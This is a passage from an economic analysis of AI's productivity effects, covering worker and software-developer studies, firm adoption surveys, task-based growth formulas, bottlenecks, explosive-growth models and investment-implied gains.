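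AI helped much less on tasks that required other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. It raised total earnings, including bonuses, by $0.34 a minute on these tasks and by $1.58 on purely analytical ones. The $0.34 gain is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But participants had only a text chatbot that could not operate the software, so the result is weak evidence about today's agents, which can. It is also unclear whether newer models helped less with these tasks than with analytical ones. Merali reports a yearly time saving of 4.8% on tasks that required other software and 10.7% on analytical ones, but adjusting for participants' backgrounds changes these figures to 9.6% and 10.5%.

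When Merali had models do the analytical tasks alone, a tenfold increase in compute raised the average quality grade by 0.51 points. The best models scored above 6 out of 7, while people without AI averaged 3.5. People who worked with a model averaged about 4.35, whichever model they had, because they improved the drafts of weak models but made those of the strongest models worse. Handing in the strongest model's answer unchanged would typically have earned the bonus.

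Merali concludes that users limit what they get out of a better model. Perhaps they could not recognize work better than their own, or they gave the model worse instructions than the researchers did. Training users might fix either problem. Until something does, part of the model improvement from added compute will not show up in the finished work.

### Extending the results over five years

Growth of 5x a year for five years comes to about 3.5 orders of magnitude. If each one cuts the time per task by 6.3%, the remaining time is:

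0.937^3.5 ≈ 0.80

Compute alone would therefore reduce the time needed by about 20% over five years. Progress of all kinds would reduce it by 8% a year, leaving 0.92⁵ ≈ 0.66 of the original time after five years, a 34% reduction. The intervals in the table are calculated from Merali's standard errors.

| Source of progress | Time saved per task after five years | Extra tasks per hour | 95% interval for the change in time |
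|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone, 2.5x a year | 12% | 14% | 30% less to 12% more |
| Compute alone, 3.6x a year | 17% | 20% | 39% less to 17% more |
| Compute alone, 5x a year | 20% | 26% | 46% less to 21% more |
| All progress, 8% a year | 34% | 52% | 55% less to 3% less |

On these estimates, the speed of compute growth makes only a modest difference to workers. If compute grows 5x a year instead of 2.5x, the time saved per task after five years rises from 12% to 20%. The last row assumes that compute keeps growing about 6x a year, as it did in the sample. If compute grew 2.5x a year while algorithms improved as before, the saving would be about 26% instead of 34%.

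The extrapolation's most important omission is models that do whole tasks alone. Participants with AI still had to work through the task themselves, using a chatbot. If a firm trusted a model to do a 26-minute task and had someone spend only five minutes checking the answer, the human time would immediately fall by about 80%, more than twice the saving the extrapolation gives for five years of progress. A smooth trend in assisted work gives no basis for predicting when a firm will be able to hand over the task.

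Other omissions could make the result too high or too low. The tasks took 20 to 60 minutes and required no coordination with colleagues, which takes up much of the time in longer projects. But participants also had little time to learn how best to use their model. Merali also derives a national productivity estimate from these results, which requires further assumptions about how much of the economy's work AI can affect.

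### Evidence from software developers

Software developers provide some of the best evidence from real workplaces because they adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomized trials of an early tool that suggests code as the developer types. Among 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, access to the tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

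Newer tools include agents that write and edit code across a whole project. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds it to the shared code.

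The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09x. Some of that increase came from changes that affected everyone, so to isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change over the same months among developers at the company whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came later, as use accumulated.

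The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. However, the company did not assign the tools at random, and other statistical methods give average effects from about 14% to 42%. Conditions at the company were also unusually good, with no limits on AI spending and a lot of recent code, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

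*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier and had not adopted it. The table shows the increase in several kinds of output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a published version of the software.

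| Output | Code completion | Agents working with the developer | Agents working alone | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 3.9x |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5x |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 1.3x |

The 180% increase in coding activity that Demirer and colleagues report is the 2.8x for commits. The last column adds effects from different groups of developers, so it does not describe anyone the researchers followed through all three generations of tools. Some of the increase may reflect timing, since people tend to try new tools when they are about to do a lot of work. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found 23% more commits. That is well below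 the effect of agents but similar to the whole effect on releases. However, the estimated effects for Docker were also smaller on outputs other than commits, so the comparison does not show that timing accounts for the whole effect on releases.

Developers who adopted Claude Code published 29% more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's assistant and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. Claude Code users may have been more skilled to begin with, so this does not establish that Claude Code was the better tool.

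The two studies give different explanations for why gains grow over time, which affects what more compute can achieve. He and colleagues associate the growth with accumulated use but cannot separate this from model improvements, because new models arrived as developers were using AI more. Demirer and colleagues looked at people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Their gains stayed roughly level while Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. Early users of code completion, whose underlying model stayed the same, showed no such rise. This suggests that better models explain the growth, though the two tools are very different. If so, firms can gain from new models without retraining their staff each time.

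### Where the gains are lost

Code becomes a product only after people review it, combine it with other code, test it and release it. When AI speeds up coding, work accumulates at these later stages. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests rose 3.1x but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5x, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The company responded by automating much of the review. The share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer also fell, from 39% to 21%. Developers reverted merged changes no more often than before, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Damage to the code's maintainability could take longer to appear.

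Demirer and colleagues describe software production as a series of stages, each of which combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. At an elasticity of zero, a stage would need them in fixed proportions, and extra code would be useless without extra human effort. With their values, and human effort unchanged, the standard formula for such a process becomes:

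Y = (0.75 × X⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here X is the factor by which output grew at one stage, and Y is the factor at the next. Code completion multiplied the number of lines by 3.28, so the formula predicts 1.54x as many changed files. Repeating the calculation for the remaining four stages gives 1.09x as many releases, close to the observed 1.10x. The researchers chose the values to fit these data, so the match is not independent evidence.

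By this formula, even if AI wrote unlimited code for free, releases would rise by less than 10% unless something else sped up the later stages. Agents do better than the formula predicts because they can also prepare pull requests and help with other later work. Further gains in shipped software therefore depend less on writing code faster than on whether new models can take over reviewing, testing and releasing.

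Users are another possible bottleneck. Developers released 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month before early 2025 and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not increase. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps and Chrome browser extensions did not increase either, although developers published more of both.

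The extra apps may be of poor quality, or people may have no time to look for them. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which. They also could not observe software that companies write for internal use, where AI might save money without producing anything to download. Still, the evidence is a reason not to assume that a 180% increase in coding activity means a 180% increase in the value of software.

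Some of the time saved with AI doesn't become output. In a survey for the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation, described in MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 28% of workers who used AI said they used the saved time to avoid overtime, and 23% said they used it for breaks or personal tasks. Shorter hours are a benefit, and they can raise output per hour without raising total output.

### How many firms use AI

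Estimates of AI adoption range from about a tenth to nearly nine-tenths, mainly because surveys differ in their respondents and questions. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used US Census Bureau data to estimate that firms employing 11% of workers had recently used AI "in producing goods and services". That share had fallen by a percentage point, and several private surveys also showed adoption leveling off.

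The share of US firms using AI has since risen from 18% to 22% over eight months, as measured by a broader Census question (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, August 2026; Alex Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, August 2026). The step from 11% to 18% is not growth, because the question's wording changed.

Company surveys give much higher figures. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports on a study that surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about AI. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) gives results from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a survey of firms that had taken part in a Goldman Sachs program for entrepreneurs.

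| Survey | Group | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, 2026 | US firms | 22% |
| Chamber of Commerce Foundation | Workers at US small businesses | 50% |
| Chamber of Commerce, 2026 | US small businesses | 66% |
| Survey of executives, late 2025 to early 2026 | Firms in four countries | 69% (US: 78%) |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | Former participants in its program | 86% |

The Census figure is probably the best guide to the typical US firm, since the bureau can survey a representative sample. If adoption kept rising by 4 percentage points every eight months, a little over half of US firms would use AI by the end of 2031. If it instead kept growing at the same percentage rate, nearly all would.

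Firms and workers can use AI without changing much about how they work. Only 15% of the firms in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated AI into their core operations. Among small-business workers who used AI, 6% used it to automate a process with little human involvement. The executives in the four-country survey used AI themselves for about 1.5 hours a week.

As @IT reports, 89% of those executives said that AI had not changed their firms' productivity over the previous three years. For the next three, they expected an average gain of 1.4%, or 2.3% in the United States, and 60% expected none. They answered before most of the 2026 models came out, and they may not notice savings spread across many small tasks. Still, the gains they reported and expected are far smaller than those researchers measure on individual tasks.

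Existing users can also increase their use of AI without changing the share of firms that use it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. A yes-or-no survey question about AI use would not capture this increase. It would appear in the revenue of AI developers, which has grown much faster than the number of adopters.

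### Why new technologies spread slowly

Economists call a technology general-purpose if many industries can use it, it keeps improving, and it leads to further inventions. Electricity is the classic example. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. It took about two more decades for their share to reach half, as the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

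A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine, which turned a long overhead shaft. Belts connected the machines to the shaft, so managers had to arrange the machines around it. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, often in new single-story buildings. Owners of working factories had little reason to tear them down, so many waited until the old equipment wore out.

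Computers also took time to raise productivity. He and colleagues cite research showing that investments in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only when firms also changed how they worked, trained people in new skills and let employees make more decisions. They found a similar pattern in their own data. AI adoption raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022, but by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. Newer projects also use more modern programming languages, which may explain part of the difference.

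In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson explain why productivity statistics can understate the benefits of a new technology at first and overstate them later. Suppose a firm with 100 employees has ten of them spend a year reorganizing its work around AI. If sales fall by 10%, measured output per worker also falls by 10%. The ten employees have created assets such as better procedures and well-organized data, but the accounts do not record these as output.

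Suppose the firm then returns all ten to their normal work and sells 20% more than it did originally. Sales go from 90 to 120, so measured productivity rises by a third from its low point. That overstates the improvement because the accounts leave out the earlier investment behind it. On a chart, the fall and later rise look like the letter J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting such hidden investment for computer hardware and software would raise the level of US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%.

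The J-curve is a plausible reason why so many executives see no effect yet, but people can too easily use it to excuse a technology that does not work, because a wasted investment looks the same at first. Evidence for the J-curve would be firms that reorganized early and later pulled ahead in sales or profit. The software company's rising output is a start, but it is measured in pull requests rather than sales.

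### Reasons AI could spread faster

Customers need less new equipment to adopt AI than they did to adopt electricity. Most office workers already have a computer and an Internet connection, and can start without waiting for a manager. According to MH&L, 19% of small-business workers said employees had mostly driven AI adoption at their firm by trying tools themselves, compared with 11% who said the organization had led it. Starting this way is quick, but employees usually cannot redesign a process that involves several departments.

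Customers can also get better models without buying new machines. A firm that has already connected an agent to its systems can often switch to a better model at little cost. In about three years, developers went from code completion to agents that work alone, while the price of a given level of AI performance kept falling. Rapid improvement might also lead some firms to wait, since any process they build around today's model could soon be out of date.

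New firms can organize around AI from the start, as new factories did with electric motors. Existing firms hold most of the customers, licenses and equipment, so newcomers may need years to change an industry. They should find this easier in software than in health care or construction.

AI differs most from electrification in that it can do some of the reorganizing itself. An agent can rewrite old software, document a procedure or review another agent's work. The software company's automated reviewers overtook human ones within months of the mandate. If models become good at this work, stronger models could both raise the potential gain and shorten the wait for it. Firms would still have to decide how much to trust them, which may take managers and regulators years where a mistake can injure someone or break the law.

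Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disagreements over whether AI will transform society depend more on beliefs about the history of technology than on technical facts. That is partly true of the comparison between AI and electricity. But researchers can address some of the disagreement by measuring how long firms take to go from trying AI to reorganizing around it. In the Goldman Sachs survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 56% to 86% between 2024 and 2026. The share that had fully integrated it, now 15%, is a better measure of that reorganization.

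## How gains at work add up to economic growth

A tool that saves workers time can raise national output substantially only if the work it speeds up makes up a large part of the economy. Published estimates of AI's effect range from adding less than 0.1 percentage points to annual growth to raising growth to more than ten times today's rate. They differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how many tasks AI will take over and how much the remaining tasks will limit overall output.

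### The task-based formula

Economists often treat an economy as a very large set of tasks. If one task accounts for 2% of all costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the cost of producing everything falls by 0.2%. Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting, justifies adding up small savings in this way. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied it to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025):

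aggregate gain = share of tasks affected × cost saving on them × labor's share of cost

The last term is included because AI saves labor but not the buildings and machines that a task also uses. The result is a gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labor and capital.

Acemoglu starts from an estimate that 19.9% of tasks are exposed to AI. He then assumes that firms can profitably automate only 23% of those, and that AI cuts labor costs on them by 27%. Labor makes up 57% of the cost:

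0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0070

An early draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), puts the gain at no more than 0.71% over ten years. That is about 0.07 percentage points a year, too small to detect in national statistics. Even this may be too high, according to the draft, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn. Other work depends more on context and has no objective measure of success for a model to learn from.

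Merali, whose experiment with consultants, analysts and managers supplies newer inputs, gets a far larger result from the same framework:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.199

The 175% productivity gain combines two findings. People with AI earned 81% more per minute than people without it, and each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%. After five years, productivity on a task would be 1.813 / 0.92⁵, or 2.75 times its level without AI. Merali uses this five-year figure, the midpoint of the decade, to represent the whole decade and concludes that AI could raise US productivity by about 20%.

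| Calculation | Tasks affected | Gain per task | Labor's share of cost | Aggregate gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 27% | 57% | 0.7% |
| Acemoglu, without the profitability filter | 19.9% | 27% | 57% | 3.1% |
| Merali | 19.9% | 175% | 57% | 19.9% |

Dropping the profitability filter multiplies the result by 4.3, and the larger gain per task multiplies it by another 6.5. Merali drops the filter because using a model costs very little compared with a professional's wage and is quickly getting cheaper.

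That seems closer to the truth for language models than 23%, which comes from a study of computer vision. A firm may have to build a vision system for its own premises, whereas it can rent a language model by the token. But firms also have to pay to connect the model to their systems and check its work, so some exposed tasks will remain unprofitable to automate even if the model is free.

### Productivity gains and cost savings

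The 175% is a rise in productivity, and the formula calls for a cost saving. A worker who is 175% more productive finishes 2.75 tasks in the time that one used to take. Each task then costs 1/2.75, or 36%, of what it did, which is a saving of 64%. With that figure, the formula gives:

0.199 × 0.64 × 0.57 ≈ 0.07

Neither paper converts productivity gains into cost savings. Acemoglu's summary specifies average cost savings at the task level, while Merali describes the input as labor cost savings "or productivity boost", as if the two were interchangeable. They nearly are when gains are small. A 27% rise in productivity is a 21% cost saving, and using 21% would lower Acemoglu's result only from 0.70% to 0.55%. For a 175% rise in productivity, using one measure instead of the other changes the result almost threefold.

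Even if AI did every exposed task at no cost, the formula would give a gain of only 11.3% (0.199 × 0.57). A gain of 20% therefore requires either more exposed tasks or an economy that shifts strongly towards the work that has become cheaper.

The 7% also depends on the starting gain. It drops to 6.6% if the starting gain is the 57% rise in earnings relative to everyone without AI, and to 4.3% if the starting gain is the 6% fall in average time per task.

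The 175% is the projected level after five years, so the 7% is better read as a five-year result than a ten-year one. It would add about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth if firms used AI for every exposed task by then, or about 0.7 points if they used it for half of those tasks.

Faster compute growth hardly changes these numbers. With no further progress in models, the 81% gain implies a saving of 45% and an aggregate gain of 5.1%. Five years of progress at the measured rate would raise the aggregate gain to 7.2%. If compute grew 2.5x a year instead of about 6x, with algorithms improving as before, the gain would be 6.7%. On this calculation, most of the benefit comes from wider use of models that already exist.

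That conclusion holds only if the share of exposed tasks stays at 19.9%. A better model may be able to do tasks that its predecessor could not, and doubling the share would double the aggregate gain. More compute could therefore matter a great deal by increasing the number of tasks AI can do, but the experiment measured only the time AI saved on tasks the researcher had chosen in advance.

### Estimates between the extremes

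Several groups have produced estimates between Acemoglu's and Merali's. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework with newer inputs. It counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. It projects that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075, as reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026).

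Karger and colleagues also summarize a 2024 paper by Aghion and Bunel, which starts from estimates of the tasks that GPT-4 could do with additional software. Its range of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year depends on how quickly firms adopt AI and how much of the exposed work they can profitably automate. Filippucci and two co-authors (2024) model the economy sector by sector and find 0.25 to 0.6 points. A 2025 OECD estimate for countries with high exposure to AI is 0.4 to 1.3 points of labor productivity growth.

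| Estimate | What it measures | Extra growth per year, percentage points | Total after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | 0.07 | 0.4% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Productivity and GDP | about 0.15 | 0.8% |
| Filippucci and co-authors | TFP | 0.25–0.6 | 1.3–3.0% |
| OECD | Labor productivity | 0.4–1.3 | 2.0–6.7% |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP | 0.5–1.3 | 2.5–6.7% |
| Merali, as published | Productivity | 1.8 | 9.5% |

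The OECD range looks higher partly because it measures labor productivity, which also rises when firms respond to better technology by buying more equipment. If capital receives a third of income, a TFP gain eventually raises output per worker by about 1.5 times as much. Dividing the OECD range by 1.5 gives roughly 0.3 to 0.9 points of TFP, which overlaps with the range Filippucci and his co-authors found.

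The formula multiplies its inputs, so moderate changes to them are enough to move the result from the lowest estimate in the table to the middle of the range. Doubling the exposed share, the profitable share and the saving per task raises Acemoglu's 0.7% eightfold, to 5.6% over ten years. None of those changes seems far-fetched for models two or three years newer than the ones in his sources.

All these figures describe a rise in the level of firms' output, spread over some years. Aghion and Bunel expect the extra growth to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas. The essay *contra acemoglu on ai* argues more broadly that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole macroeconomic impact but excludes its most important channels. The task formula counts savings on work that people already do, so it omits new kinds of products and faster invention. This is a fair objection to using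 0.07 points as an upper limit, but it doesn't show how large the missing effects are or that they would arrive within five years.

### Bottlenecks

Even a very large improvement in one kind of work has a limited effect if the economy also needs other kinds. The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, as it did with code and the human work needed to release it. The higher the elasticity, the more one kind of work can make up for a lack of another.

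Take an economy with two equally important tasks and an elasticity of 0.5. If productivity in one task rises by a factor of X and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of:

Y = 1 / (0.5 / X + 0.5)

When X is 10, output rises 1.8x. When X is 100, it rises 1.98x, and however large X becomes, it never exceeds 2x.

That calculation keeps every worker in the same task. If people can move from the automated task to the other one, the limits are higher:

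Y = 1 / (0.5 / √X + 0.5)²

Output now rises 2.3x when X is 10, and the limit is 4x. The limit doubles because twice as many people end up doing the task that AI cannot do.

The next table extends the example to economies in which AI makes a larger or smaller share of the work almost free.

| Share of work AI makes almost free | Output if workers stay where they are | Output if freed workers all move |
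|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x | 1.6x |
| 50% | 2x | 4x |
| 90% | 10x | 100x |
| 99% | 100x | 10,000x |

Automation raises output modestly at first and enormously as it nears completion. Increasing the share of work that is automated from 90% to 99% raises output far more than increasing it from zero to 50%. People who expect AI not to do a few essential kinds of work can therefore predict a limited effect on growth, even if they expect it to be extraordinarily good at everything else.

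The right-hand column assumes that displaced office workers can quickly become electricians, for example, and that there is enough equipment for all of them. Over five years, the actual result will probably be closer to the middle column.

The elasticity also explains when Merali's published figure would be correct. Labor in exposed tasks makes up 11.3% of all costs, and productivity there rises 2.75x. If workers and spending can shift between tasks, the aggregate gain is:

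| Elasticity of substitution | Aggregate gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 9.7% |
| 1 | 12.2% |
| 2 | 19.9% |

The exact formula reduces to Merali's at an elasticity of 2, where people would have to respond to cheaper analysis and reports by buying so much more of them that these tasks took a larger share of all spending. That could happen for some services, but the paper gives no evidence for it across the economy and assumes that the mix of tasks stays fixed. An elasticity of 0 fits a fixed mix best. At that elasticity, a 7.2% fall in cost lets the same resources produce 7.8% more.

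### How growth could become explosive

In models of explosive growth, AI can replace people in nearly all work, which removes the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* argues that once AI automates most important tasks, economic growth would rise to at least ten times its present rate.

In an ordinary economy, firms can build machines much faster than the population grows. If output is proportional to capital^(1/3) × labor^(2/3), doubling the capital without adding workers raises output by only 26% but doubles the cost of replacing what wears out. Eventually investment pays only for replacements, and growth from adding capital stops.

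If AI can do everything that workers do, a firm can buy labor in the same way it buys machines. Doubling both doubles output, so investment no longer suffers from diminishing returns. The growth rate becomes:

share of output reinvested × annual output per dollar of equipment − share of equipment that wears out each year

For illustration, if people reinvested 45% of output, each dollar of equipment produced a dollar of output a year, and 15% of equipment wore out each year, growth would be 0.45 × 1 − 0.15, or 30% a year. If each dollar of equipment produced only 50 cents of output, growth would be 7.5%.

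In a similar example, Epoch AI imagines software that is as useful per FLOP as a human brain, using an estimate that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a year of one brain's computation costs about $79,000. Reinvesting around 45% of output in computing hardware would then push growth above 30% a year, even with no new inventions and no fall in chip prices.

Automated research would make growth accelerate instead of settling at a high rate. Unlike a machine, an idea can be used by everyone at once. Doubling an economy's workers and equipment doubles its output with existing methods. The extra researchers also find better methods, so output more than doubles.

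On this view, larger populations produced more ideas, which supported still larger populations, so growth sped up over much of human history. The loop weakened in the twentieth century, when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it, because companies can manufacture chips and copy software much faster than people can raise children.

In theory, such acceleration could produce infinite output in a finite time. If output takes ten years to double and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would take 10 / 0.2, or 50 years. Energy, materials or some other physical limit would have to stop the process first, so the useful question is how fast growth would be by then.

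### From compute to automation

Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, connects these growth mechanisms to compute. Investment pays for chips and for research into better hardware and algorithms, which increase effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of tasks. Automating these tasks raises output, and investors put some of that output back into compute.

This model expresses the five-step argument from compute to output as equations, including the feedback from revenue to investment. It depends on how much effective compute would automate all tasks, which nobody has measured.

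If compute grows 5x a year and efficiency grows 3x, effective compute rises by about 1.18 orders of magnitude a year. If compute grew only 2.5x a year, with the same efficiency growth, the rise would be about 0.88 orders of magnitude.

| Extra effective compute needed for full automation | Compute grows 5x a year | Compute grows 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 orders of magnitude | 5.1 years | 6.9 years |
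| 10 orders of magnitude | 8.5 years | 11.4 years |

The compute trend can help forecasters estimate a date only if they know the threshold, however precisely they know the growth rate. More compute alone might also not be enough to reach the threshold, for example if robots needed data about physical work that no one had collected.

GATE also assumes that investors look ahead and spend the amount that makes the economy best off over time. Actual investors do not know the threshold either. They lend in stages and ask for guarantees, so they could invest much less than the model predicts, even if the full investment would pay off.

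### Assumptions and objections

Explosive growth within five years would require all of the following:

- AI can replace people in nearly every task, including physical work and research.
- Firms are free to use it that way.
- Companies can build chips, power plants and robots quickly enough.
- Owners reinvest a large part of the extra output.
- New ideas do not become harder to find faster than automated research grows.

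Even supporters take these conditions seriously. In a 2024 review, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if developers create AI that can broadly replace human labor, according to Karger and colleagues. They list regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of making AI do what people intend as possible obstacles. Epoch AI's older essay put the chance of transformative AI arriving before 2043 at 47%, and neither estimate supports a confident forecast for 2031.

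Investment would have to rise by an unprecedented amount. World output was $118 trillion in 2025, and 45% of that is about $53 trillion a year, more than 50 times the $1 trillion annual rate that Epoch AI expected worldwide AI capex to approach in 2026. Either households would have to consume much less for a while, or output would have to grow first and fund the investment later. The second is more plausible but takes longer.

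Physical work may be the hardest condition to meet on this schedule. According to Epoch AI, people could do nearly 40% of US jobs entirely from home, and those jobs produce a disproportionate share of GDP. If remote jobs made up half of all work and AI took over that half, the two-task example gives twice the output with workers staying where they are, in line with the doubling that 80,000 Hours suggests. Over five years, a doubling would mean growth of about 15% a year, followed by a slowdown unless robots or faster research removed the remaining bottleneck.

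Research may also have bottlenecks. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) summarizes work by Aghion and two co-authors in which AI's effect on growth depends on how easily tasks can replace one another and on how effort turns into ideas. In the two-task formula, the task that becomes almost free could be suggesting new drugs, and the other would be running years of clinical trials.

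However, AI might also improve the slow task, for instance by choosing better candidates for trials so that fewer fail. This is a strong reason not to assume that today's bottlenecks will last for decades. It is less persuasive for a five-year forecast, because AI would first have to become good enough to remove the bottlenecks, and people would then have to change laboratories, laws and factories.

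### The gain that AI investment presupposes

Another approach is to ask how productive AI would have to become for current investment to pay off. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) use capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. They expect it to reach $755 billion in 2026 and $1,090 billion in 2027.

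They reason that a firm buys equipment until the last dollar just earns its required return. If the equipment becomes 2.7 times as productive, the firm will want 2.7 times as much of it. They assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year and that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced those losses. These assumptions imply an initial stock of $155 billion / 0.25, or $620 billion.

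From 2024 to 2027, the five companies spend $2,452 billion. That has to cover both the expansion and the replacement of worn-out equipment in a larger stock. The implied rise in productivity is:

(2,452 / 620 + 1 − 0.25) / (1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7

In Wachter and Wachter's model, the AI sector produces about 3.1% of output, so multiplying its output by 2.7 adds 1.7 × 3.1%, or about 5%, to GDP. They then allow for a jump of the same size in 2029 and another in 2030, each with 50% probability.

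| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Only the initial jump comes from investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% for each later jump because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, so the probabilities in the table are not a measured forecast. Even the moderate scenario depends partly on spending that had not happened when they wrote. Their estimate for 2027 makes up 44% of the four-year total, and no company had given official guidance for that year.

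The calculation also assumes that the investment will at least break even, which is in doubt. Wachter and Wachter say that it identifies the gain managers believe in but does not establish that the gain has occurred. Many managers can make the same mistake, as they did when telecommunications companies laid far too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s.

Competition gives the companies another reason to overbuild. If each hopes to win most of the market, each may build enough to serve it, although they cannot all succeed. The productivity gain implied by each company's spending ranges from 2.0x for Amazon to 6.1x for Oracle, so their spending does not reflect a shared estimate.

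The model also makes a generous assumption about how gains in the AI sector raise GDP. It adds AI output to everything else and leaves the rest of the economy unchanged, so the rest of the economy never limits the gains from AI. In the singularity scenario, the productivity of the AI sector, which has 3.1% of output, rises 19.5-fold in total. If the elasticity of substitution between AI output and other output were 0.5, that increase would raise GDP by only 3%. The 58% gain therefore depends on people finding valuable uses for vastly more AI output without needing much more of anything else. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that how well AI can substitute for the rest of the economy is highly uncertain.

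Investment in AI can raise measured GDP before AI makes anyone more productive. A new data center counts toward GDP even if it later stands empty. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment produced about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in US GDP in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. That is more than 0.4 percentage points, about six times the annual productivity gain that Acemoglu estimates. Strong GDP growth during the construction boom is therefore poor evidence about AI's effect on productivity.

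The true gain could also be larger than 2.7x, because cautious managers might invest too little. And companies can overbuild a technology that still transforms the economy. US railroad track grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, and owners eventually abandoned about 63% of it, mostly after cars and highways took over. GDP per person still rose 2.8x between 1850 and 1910. A fall in AI investment before 2031 would slow the growth of training compute, but it would not by itself show that the productivity gains were not real.

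## What forecasters expect and how past extrapolations have fared

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists in late 2025 and early 2026. The economists expected AI to become much more capable by 2030 but forecast almost no change in US economic growth.

### A survey with three scenarios

The survey's respondents were 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). They spent an average of about eight hours on it. They gave probabilities for three scenarios describing AI at the end of 2030. A capability counted only if AI could deliver it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

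| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability | Economists' median growth forecast, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance coding jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% a year |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance coding jobs that take five days | 47.4% | 2.6% a year |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks, better than people | 14.0% | 3.3% a year |

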